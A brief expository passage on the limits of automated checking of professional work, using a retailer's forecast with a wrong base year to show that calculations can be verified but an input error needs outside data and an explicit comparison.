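Most professional work can't be written as a formal proof, but a computer can check parts of it. For instance, it could confirm every calculation in the retailer's forecast. To find the wrong base year, it would also need the 2025 accounts and an instruction to compare the starting figure with them.
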